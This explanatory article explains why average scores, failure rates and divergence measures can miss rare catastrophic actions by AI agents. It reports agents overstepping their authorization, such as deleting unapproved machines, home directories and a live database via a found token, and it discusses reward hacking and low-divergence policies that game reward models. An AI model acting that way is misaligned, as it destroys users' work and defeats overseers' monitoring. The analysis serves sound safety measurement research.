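# Why average-distribution metrics can miss single catastrophic actions by AI agents

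## What counts as a catastrophic action, and what do behavioral metrics record?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act outside the conversation, for example by running code, sending messages or deleting files. Developers who want to know whether an agent is safe usually observe it on many tasks and summarize the results in a few figures, such as an average score, a failure rate, or a measure of how much its behavior differs from the previous version's. These figures describe the agent's typical behavior, but the worst harm may come from one action in a million. If that action becomes more frequent, the agent can become far more dangerous while nearly everything else it does stays the same. Insurers and banks have long had statistical methods for rare, very large losses, but how useful those methods are for AI agents is still partly an open question.

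### Deletions in the middle of ordinary work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model family, describes an episode from the company's internal use. A user had authorized an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, to delete three named remote virtual machines. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking. It killed active processes and force-removed worktrees, the working copies in which programmers keep changes they have not yet committed to the permanent record. It later acknowledged that it may have destroyed uncommitted work on one of the machines, and it stopped after the user objected.

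Nothing before the substitution would have stood out in a log. The user wanted machines deleted, the agent had permission to delete them, and empty lookup results are routine in agent work.

The day after the card's date, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Willison (2026) reproduces OpenAI's explanation of "a handful" of such reports. Most commonly, the user had given the agent full access to the computer with no sandbox (a sealed-off area for running code). The model tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Deleting the temporary folder would have been routine cleanup. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that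 Joey Kudish, a developer who had backups, said the agent finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he never requested.

An earlier case was similar. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the hosting company Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and used it in a single request that deleted the live database's storage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

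These accounts show how the harm happened more clearly than how lasting it was. Railway recovered the PocketOS data. Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database in 2025, also said it had restored the data, according to Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a more permanent loss, the finished edit of a Swedish television season, but the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI after its own investigation. The public record therefore contains many single actions that did serious damage during harmless tasks, but few that most people would call catastrophes.

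### Actions, policies and losses

An action is one tool call, such as running a command or sending a request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes customers' agents at this level because Anthropic cannot see how customers built them. A trajectory is the sequence of actions in a task, together with what the tools returned. A policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. In practice, it consists of the model, its instructions and its settings.

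A behavioral distribution is a tally of the actions a policy takes on the tasks that users actually bring, such as file edits, searches, and deletions. It depends on the tasks as well as the policy, since an agent that never encounters a token for a live database can't misuse one.

Severity is the size of the harm an action causes, or would cause if it went through. Blocked actions count because a deletion that a safeguard stops is still evidence about the agent's policy. A catastrophic action is a single action whose harm exceeds a stated severity limit and which nobody can readily undo. Whether anyone can undo an action often depends on the agent's environment. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway customers had 48 hours to reverse a storage deletion made through the company's dashboard, but deletions made through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since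 added the 48-hour delay there too, so the same behavior by the same agent would now be much less severe.

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses a stricter definition, calling a behavior catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world", so no rate of it is tolerable. OpenAI judged the July deletions both by their rate and by this stricter standard. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company said that they were extremely rare and also that they should not happen at all. A dollar limit is less strict, but it can be used in calculations.

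OpenAI's severity scale runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the behavior is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not observed in GPT-5.6 Sol. By these definitions, an accident cannot reach level 4 however much damage it does, so an unapproved deletion of one project folder and an accidental wipe of a company's only database could both be level 3.

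Attach a cost to every action and the behavioral distribution becomes a loss distribution, which gives the probability of a loss of each size. Its tail is the rare, most severe part. Tails differ in how fast they thin out. In a light tail, the chance of a loss above *x* shrinks at least as fast as an exponential. In a heavy tail it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Take two loss distributions that both average $10:

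- With the exponential formula e^(−x/10), a loss above $100 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and a loss above $200 about 1 in 485 million.
- With the heavy-tailed formula (1 + x/10)^(−2), the chances are 1 in 121 and 1 in 441.

Light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions of losses can be hard to tell apart by their averages. But when the tail is heavy, one loss can exceed all the others combined, so a long run of small losses is much weaker evidence that the next one will also be small than it would be with a light tail.

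### What monitors report

The most common metric is an average score. OpenAI tests whether its models can finish a coding job without overwriting changes that testers have planted in the workspace. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for avoiding overwrites, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from its public API, on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). It then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings within each group. Calls that deployed bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. A group could get that average because every call carries modest risk, or because most calls are trivial and a few are ruinous.

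A failure rate is the share of actions that break some rule. For example, OpenAI estimated that a grader would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol as violating its harassment policy. Anthropic reported that 0.8% of tool calls, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That rate measures exposure more than failure, since most such calls presumably do no harm.

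Monitors also report how far a model's behavior has moved from a baseline, usually its predecessor. The simplest version compares a single rate. For example, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns under GPT-5.5 to 0.07% under GPT-5.6 Sol. A divergence score compares the entire behavioral distribution and condenses every difference into one number. The best-known such score is Kullback-Leibler divergence.

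These figures still have some value. OpenAI's comparison showed GPT-5.6 Sol taking level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the company published that before the public complaints about deleted files began. It added that the absolute rates remained low. That may well have been true, but a user with no backups could learn very little from it about how much they might lose in the next deletion. Anthropic also acknowledges that its own reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

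### A fleet with one expensive mistake in it

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a month. Two percent of the calls are routine errors that cost $10 each to fix. A call can also cause a catastrophe that costs $5 million. A software update raises the chance of this from 1 in 100 million per call to 1 in 1 million and changes nothing else.

If each call has probability *p* of being catastrophic, it has probability 1 − *p* of not being so. When the calls are independent, the chance that all *N* of them avoid catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and therefore

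P(at least one catastrophe in *N* calls) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *N* at one million, this gives about 1% a month before the update and about 63% after it.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe per call | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected catastrophes per month | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one in a month | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| Share of calls that go wrong | 2.000001% | 2.0001% |
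| Expected routine losses per month | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected catastrophic losses per month | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected total losses per month | $250,000 | $5,200,000 |

After the update the fleet should expect one catastrophe a month on average, yet the chance of having any is only 63%, because about a quarter of months bring two or more and 37% bring none. A single catastrophe costs as much as 25 months of routine errors. (Strictly speaking, a loss distribution with a largest possible value has no heavy tail. The fleet shares the feature that matters, which is that one event can dominate the total.)

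The independence assumption may not hold. The July deletions clustered around one bug under one set of permissions, and a fleet whose agents all run the same model could easily have many accidents in one month and none for a year. For a given average number of catastrophes, a shared cause lowers the probability of having at least one in a month below the formula's value and raises the probability of having several.

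### Three separate failures

The failure rate barely changes after the update because it doesn't measure severity. A $10 error and a $5 million error each count once, so the rate rises only from 2.000001% to 2.0001%. If the update had also cut routine errors from 2% to 1.98%, the overall rate would have fallen, and a dashboard would have shown an improvement even though the company saved $2,000 a month on small errors and added $4.95 million a month in expected losses. More data would not help, since the rate would look just as good if the company had monitored every call the fleet made.

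An average score can include severity and still dilute it. On a 10-point risk scale, with the catastrophe at 10 and every other call at 1, the update raises the mean by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. Averaging in dollars works much better because dollars have no ceiling. The expected loss per call rises from $0.25 to $5.20. But a fleet that wasted $5.20 on every call would have the same average, and its owner could budget for that loss. Measures such as expected shortfall, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, are designed to distinguish the two situations.

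Dilution affects how agents behave when developers train them on an average. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests in settings that occasionally contained a hidden hazard, so acting without checking usually worked but sometimes did damage. They trained the agents with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that favors attempts scoring above their group's average. On one benchmark, where the hazard occurred in 10% of episodes, this training raised the model Qwen3-8B's completion of safe tasks from 64.8% to 85.9%, but it also raised the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm from 31.2% to 86.3%. When the penalties were multiplied by 4 or 8, most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation, partly because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which cancels much of the increase. If an average can obscure the harm from a one-in-ten hazard,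 there is little reason to expect it to reveal the fleet's one-in-a-million harm.

The remaining failure is that the sample may not contain the event at all. Suppose the company tests the updated agents on 10,000 calls before release. The formula gives about a 1% chance that the test includes a catastrophic call. Otherwise, the data contain only routine errors, at $0.20 per call, the same as before the update. Even the complete record of the first month in service has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe. For rarer behavior, the Alignment Research Center points out that billions of samples might not include a single input that triggers it. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, it found four serious incidents, one of which its first scan had missed. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment that severe. Scoring each call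 by its cost, or giving extra weight to the worst calls, does not help if the sample contains no catastrophic call.

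## How can a divergence score stay near zero while expected harm multiplies?

Developers like divergence scores partly because they require only the probability of each action under the old and new policies, not a list of possible failures. But those probabilities don't measure how severe an action's consequences are, so the score can stay near zero after the fleet's update while expected harm multiplies, even if the company knows every probability exactly.

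### Four measures of change

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability of action *x* before the update and *p*(*x*) its probability afterward. *Q* and *P* are the corresponding distributions over all actions.

Total variation adds up the absolute changes in probability and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

The result is the share of calls that has moved from some actions to others, so it runs from 0 to 1. (van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, leave out the half, which doubles every value.)

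Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, weighting each action by its new probability:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping the two policies changes the value, and it is infinite if the new policy can take an action that the old one could not.

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite. It takes the KL divergence of each policy from the average of the two, then averages the results. With base-2 logarithms, it never exceeds 1. Many researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

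Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order, *α*:

D(*P*‖*Q*) = 1/(*α* − 1) × ln Σ *p*(*x*)^*α* × *q*(*x*)^(1 − *α*)

Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence as its order approaches 1. It becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all actions *x* as the order grows without limit. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that between these limits it never decreases as the order rises.

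In the fleet, the update raises the probability of a catastrophe from 0.00000001 to 0.000001 and lowers the total probability of ordinary calls by the same amount. Total variation is therefore 0.00000099. The catastrophe adds 0.000001 × ln 100, or 0.0000046, to the KL divergence, and the slightly rarer ordinary calls subtract about 0.0000010, which leaves 0.0000036 nats. But the mean loss per call rises from $0.25 to $5.20.

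For comparison, a different update does no harm. The agents have two interchangeable search tools, each used in 10% of calls, and the update moves 1% of all calls from one tool to the other.

| Measure | Catastrophes become 100 times likelier | 1% of calls switch search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.00000099 | 0.01 |
| KL, new from old (nats) | 0.0000036 | 0.0010 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.0007 | 0.019 |
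| Rényi, order 2 | 0.000098 | 0.0020 |
| Rényi, order 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0030 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.23 | 0.0040 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 4.6 | 0.095 |
| Change in mean loss per call | +$4.95 | $0 |

Total variation is about 10,000 times larger for the harmless update, and KL divergence is nearly 280 times larger. An alarm set low enough to catch the dangerous update would go off for almost any change in the agents' behavior. Adding up KL divergence over a month of calls does not help, because it is additive over independent calls and both totals grow by the same factor, reaching 3.6 nats for the dangerous update and about 1,000 for the harmless one.

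Higher orders of Rényi divergence reverse the ranking. The catastrophe's term in the sum is *p* × (*p*/*q*)^(*α* − 1), and since *p*/*q* is 100, raising the order *α* by 1 multiplies the term by 100. With these numbers, that outweighs the event's rarity by order 3. But the score still doesn't depend on severity. If an obscure spell-checking tool went from 1 call in 100 million to 1 in a million, the infinite-order score would be the same 4.6.

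### Grouping and smoothing

The table assumes that the company counts catastrophic calls as a separate type of action. Published scores are usually much coarser. *COGENT* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the proportions in which agents and human computer users perform eight physical actions, such as clicking, scrolling and typing. A click that opens a menu and a click that confirms a deletion both count as clicks. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to check whether an agent chooses tools in similar proportions each time it attempts a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same measure as one of twelve indicators of reliability.

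A call's effect often depends on its target, which a tally of call types doesn't record. In the July home-directory deletions, the agent was supposed to delete one folder and deleted another. If each of the fleet's catastrophes likewise replaces a deletion that would have been harmless, the share of deletions doesn't change, and every divergence between the two tallies is zero, including the infinite-order one that had been 4.6. If the catastrophes instead replace other types of call, and deletions make up 3% of the total, that share grows to 3.000099% and the infinite-order divergence is 0.000033.

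This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that merging categories can lower a Rényi divergence but never raise it (*Rényi Divergence and Majorization*, 2010). Finer categories would help. For example, the company could count deletions outside the working folder separately. But then somebody has to think of the dangerous actions in advance, and the score was attractive because it needed no such list.

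Smoothing causes a related problem. Suppose the logs from before and after the update each have a million calls, with no catastrophe before and one after. The KL divergence between the tallies is infinite, but any new harmless action would make it infinite too, so an infinite score isn't very useful. Analysts commonly avoid this by adding a small count to every category. If they add 1, the catastrophe has a count of one before the update and two after it, and the KL divergence drops from infinity to 0.0000004 nats. Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no smoothing, but it is only half a millionth of a bit here. A new action adds almost nothing to either score if it is rare.

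Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure. Their separate safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its mean severity and subtracts the product from 1. The product has the right form for expected harm, but severity can only be 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If each of the fleet's calls were a task and each routine error a low-severity violation, the score would start at about 0.995 and the update would lower it by a millionth. On this scale, the catastrophe is 4 times as bad as a routine error, although its dollar cost is 500,000 times as high.

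### Scores for an agent's overall behavior

Some researchers combine many signals into one score, hoping that a dangerous change will show up in at least one of them. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures into an Agent Stability Index between 0 and 1. Three concern tools: how often the agents call each one, in what order, and with what parameter values (measured by KL divergence). The rest cover the consistency of answers and reasoning, coordination between agents, answer length, new kinds of errors, and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions of a workflow are the baseline. After that, the index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

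Under Rath's weights, no measure makes up more than a tenth of the index, so if any one of them fell from a perfect score to zero while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be at least 0.90. Three would have to collapse before the alarm went off. A single ruinous deletion is only one interaction out of 50. People would presumably step in afterward, but none of the twelve measures records how much damage the deletion did.

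Rath designed the index to detect gradual decline, and a slow alarm may be sensible for that purpose. However, the evidence for the index is thin and comes from 847 simulated workflows, with agents modeled on GPT-4 and two Claude models of the same era. Tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in systems that had drifted, but these results provide little evidence of how the index would perform on a real fleet of agents.

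In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) use probabilities instead of counts. They give a model the history up to each step of a recorded trajectory and measure the probability it assigns to the recorded action. Two agents are close together on the map if they assign similar probabilities to the same recorded actions. The main map covers 100 open-weight models, scored on 500 trajectories (10,388 steps in total) from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

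In a separate test with eight models, the researchers ran the agents and measured the KL divergence between their trajectories directly. The map's estimates put the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95) but were typically 7.5 times too high. Models close together on the map also tended to behave alike when run, as judged partly by the Jensen-Shannon distance between their action-type frequencies.

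A method like this could detect the fleet's update before any catastrophe. Suppose one of the recorded steps is the ruinous deletion, and the update multiplies its probability in that situation by 100. The logarithm of that probability rises by 4.6, which anyone who looked at that entry would notice. The overall distance is less helpful, because spreading the change over 10,388 steps reduces its contribution to about 0.045.

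Fujikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure differences between agents in situations the recordings never reach, so somebody has to put the deletion into the recordings. The method also needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

### Small divergence, unlimited mean

Developers also use KL divergence as a restraint during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgments scores a language model's answers. Training aims to increase this score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model, the version that training started from. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its base will not learn to give answers that the reward model badly overrates.

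Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on the tail of the distribution. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution *Q* with a finite mean, there is a distribution *P* with an arbitrarily large mean whose KL divergence from *Q* is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs such a distribution:

1. Pick a high threshold *t* and a target *c*.
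2. Raise the probability of a value above *t* to *c*/*t*, and scale down everything below *t* to make room.
3. The added probability is close to *c*/*t* and lands on values above *t*, so the mean rises by about *c* or more, however high *t* is.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (*c*/*t*) × ln(1/*Q*(above *t*)). In a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the product shrinks toward zero as *t* rises.

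Both loss distributions from the previous section average $10, but only the heavy-tailed one lets the divergence approach zero. With *c* at $1,000, the construction raises the mean of the heavy-tailed distribution, (1 + *x*/10)^(−2), to about $2,010. That mean stays the same as the threshold rises, while the KL divergence falls from 0.015 nats at $1 million to 0.000022 at $1 billion and 0.00000003 at $1 trillion. For the exponential distribution, the logarithm in step 4 is *t*/10, so the divergence stays at about 100 nats however high the threshold.

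Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the difference in means goes to zero as the divergence does. Reweighting probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the value raises the mean by a given amount with the least KL divergence. The resulting mean is finite in a light tail if the factor is mild enough, but infinite in a heavy tail, because any such factor eventually grows faster than the probabilities fall.

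Kwa and colleagues apply this to rewards that consist of an answer's true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn enormous rewards with almost no divergence from the base model, yet are no more useful than it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing of value, which is milder than a catastrophic action. But Theorem 1 holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including losses. A real company's losses are limited, so their mean can't grow indefinitely, but the fleet's 21-fold rise in mean loss at a divergence of 0.0000036 nats is a bounded version of the same effect.

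The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may well not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalized training would more likely raise reward and divergence together.

The researchers also checked whether the problem already existed in practice, using two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores on random text did too, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats, yet gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

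This is fairly reassuring about those two models, which are small by current standards, but less informative about others. Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. The researchers' proof that KL-penalized training works when tails are light also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and the researchers doubt that they are. Capping rewards would rule out heavy tails, but they note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to take huge losses into account.

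### Staying close to an imitation

A KL penalty is also only as good as the base model, which for language models is an imitation of human writing. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitation but very far from the people being imitated. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator and the new policy both give it a 1% chance. The new policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the people's is only 0.01 nats, but the new policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

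The paper's main theorem shows why even an ideal imitator cannot rule such actions out. This imitator assigns weight to every program that could have produced the human behavior it has observed, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on takes whatever actions earn the most reward. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well, so the longer one keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter, where Δ is the extra length in bits.

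A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward can exploit this. Its total KL divergence from the imitator has a limit that depends on Δ, but not on how long the policy continues or how people would have behaved. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly as data is added.

No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model played a student. An agent trained from the same base model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, from the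 switch to silence, and staying silent added little. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's conversations better than the agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but silence was at least as common in them. The researchers therefore recommend that developers watch total KL divergence instead of the average per token. The teacher's silence was not catastrophic, but it shows that a model with a low average divergence can behave in a way that people in its training data almost certainly never did.

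They also propose a "pessimistic" imitator, which would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans gives it, and ask for help with the remaining probability. If none of the humans would ever take an action, the imitator would very probably give it zero probability, and so would any policy at a finite KL divergence from the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

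### What a small score guarantees

Divergence scores do come with guarantees, and defenders can fairly point out that these are theorems. If no action can cost more than *L*, then

change in mean loss ≤ *L* × TV.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses the same fact to derive a limit on how much a bounded reward can improve. In the fleet, *L* is $5 million and total variation is 0.00000099. Their product is $4.95, exactly how much the mean loss rose, so the guarantee could not have been tighter. A total variation of about one in a million was large enough to matter because the company could lose $5 million in one call.

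The formula is hard to apply in practice. To ensure that the mean loss rises by less than 10 cents per call, the company would have to keep total variation below 0.00000002, or one call in 50 million. The harmless switch of search tools exceeds that limit by a factor of 500,000, so the formula allows for a rise of up to $50,000 per call when the true change is zero.

KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which is 0.0013 for the dangerous update. That would allow the mean loss to rise by about $6,700 per call, and some policies can cause harm close to that scale. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per call would allow the chance of a catastrophe to rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000, at an expected cost of roughly $4,800 per call.

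This reasoning assumes a maximum loss. Mroueh calls that assumption unrealistic for reward models, whose scores have no built-in limit, and proves an alternative for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Under that condition, expected reward can rise by at most √(2*σ*² × KL), where *σ* measures the spread of rewards under the base model. Harm from agents may have heavier tails. The damage an agent with a live database token can do presumably has a maximum, but few companies could say what it is, and if their estimate is ten times too low, the limit they calculate from it will also be ten times too low.

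A bound based on order-2 Rényi divergence can use the standard deviation of the loss instead of its maximum. The divergence equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*))²/*q*(*x*), and the mean loss can change by at most the old standard deviation times √χ². For the fleet, that limit is $500 × 0.0099, or $4.95 again. But nearly all of the $500 comes from the possibility of a catastrophe. If the company estimated the standard deviation from a month without one, it would get $1.40.

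The divergence of infinite order gives the strongest guarantee. If it equals *D*, no event has become more than e^*D* times as likely. For the fleet, no event is more than 100 times as likely as before, so the mean loss can be at most 100 × $0.25, or $25 per call. Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing individuals, relies on this property. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that the standard limits the infinite-order divergence between an algorithm's outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record.

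A privacy engineer can prove the limit because they choose the random noise that the algorithm adds. A developer comparing two agents has to estimate the ratio, and the largest ratio is usually the hardest to estimate because it tends to belong to an action that rarely occurred. The fleet's baseline rate is one catastrophe in 100 months of service, so a shorter log will most likely contain no catastrophes from the old version, and the estimated ratio will be either infinite or determined by the smoothing. Developers with access to the model can do better for a single action in a single situation by calculating its probability under both versions. But the guarantee has to hold for every action in every situation, which is too many to check.

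Even if we know the ratio exactly, we also need the old probability to work out the risk. Knowing that an action is at most 100 times likelier is reassuring if its old probability was 1 in a trillion, but much less so if it was 1 in 10,000, because the new probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

### Rényi penalties in training

During training, developers can penalize large ratios and test whether the resulting model behaves better, without having to certify every ratio. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in five test environments, a chi-squared penalty often did better than a KL penalty at preventing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Penalizing differences in the situations a policy brought about also worked consistently better than penalizing differences in its actions. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, policies that chose similar actions produced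 very different glucose levels in patients.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a Rényi divergence of order above 1. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the gain in average reward finite, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The weight that the optimal policy gives an answer grows exponentially with reward under a KL limit, but only as a power of the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold under a Rényi limit. Answers below that threshold get no weight.

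The theorem rules out unlimited gains, but it does not show that a small divergence means a small gain, because its limit on the gain contains constants that remain when the divergence is zero. It also assumes a tail that falls at least as fast as e^(−*x*^*θ*), up to scale, for some positive *θ*. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws such as (1 + *x*/10)^(−2) do not. For a power law, Hölder's inequality shows that the mean stays finite if the order is high enough, which for this tail means above 2.

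In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with orders from 1 (which is KL) to 10. A small reward model supplied the training signal, and a stronger one, not used in training, evaluated the answers. The researchers made the small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps every answer's rank but greatly exaggerates the extremes. They do not claim that the scores were heavy-tailed to begin with.

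When rewards were artificially exaggerated, the stronger model's ratings under a KL penalty first rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, the ratings generally rose and then leveled off. In a second experiment, without artificial exaggeration, an attacking model searched for nonsensical token sequences that a reward model overrated. Penalties of order 2 and 4 again prevented the late decline seen under KL.

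Part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. The researchers kept the penalty's weight at 1 for every order, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same change in behavior was penalized at least as much at order 10 as at order 1. A KL penalty with a larger weight might also have prevented some of the collapse.

Judging from the fleet's numbers, the order also seems to matter a great deal. At order 2, the fleet's hundredfold increase in catastrophes adds 0.000098 to the penalty, a twentieth of what switching search tools adds, so the penalty would do little to discourage it during training. At order 4, the same increase adds 0.23. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to choose the order. Their models wrote text and used no tools, and the evaluation tracked average ratings on 128 held-out prompts at a time, far too few to show whether a one-in-a-million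 output had become more common.

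## How many actions must be observed before a rare one shows up?

How long a company has to watch its agents before a clean record means much follows from the formula for the fleet's monthly risk.

### The rule of three

By that formula, *n* independent calls all avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A company that has seen *n* clean calls can use this to rule out high values of *p*, the chance of catastrophe per call. By convention, it rules out any value that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, which solves

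(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the fleet, it gives these bounds:

| Clean calls | Time in service | 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate | Expected monthly loss at that rate | Chance of a record this clean after the update |
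|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | (test before release) | 300 in a million | $1.5 billion | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 month | 3 in a million | $15 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 3 months | 1 in a million | $5 million | 5% |
| 300 million | 25 years | 1 in 100 million | $50,000 | practically zero |

A clean month therefore cannot exclude a rate of 3 in a million, which is three times the rate after the update and 300 times the rate before it. It is weak evidence that the fleet is safe, because a clean month is only 2.7 times as likely under the old version (99%) as under the new one (37%). A month with at least one catastrophe is more than 60 times as likely under the new version. The company would learn far more from a catastrophe, which would cost $5 million, than from a clean month.

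In the last row, even a company that never updates its agents would need 25 years without a catastrophic action to show that their rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million. Agents with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of going that long without one.

Safety tests before release usually cover far fewer actions than a month of service. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts, a set of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight test sets in the review has. The same sets do much better at a harm rate of 1 in 100, where 299 prompts are enough. A test that finds no harm still gives an upper bound on the harm rate, which laboratories could publish at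 no extra cost. For example, finding no harm in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%.

The approximation is less accurate for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses that formula to criticize a rule that would let an agent take a type of action unsupervised after a person had approved ten in a row. Ten clean trials leave an upper bound of 26%, so they don't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. Even a much lower failure rate can be alarming if the agent acts often. At 0.5%, 1,000 unsupervised actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

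### When calls are not independent

The *n* in the rule of three counts independent trials, and a million calls may contain far fewer. Suppose the fleet's catastrophes come ten at a time, because one bug affects many agents at once. After a clean month, the upper bound on the bug's rate is about three appearances a month. Each appearance causes ten catastrophes, so the upper bound on the catastrophe rate rises from 3 in a million calls to 30 in a million. If the updated fleet still averages one catastrophe a month, the bug appears only once every ten months on average, which raises the chance of a clean month from 37% to 90%.

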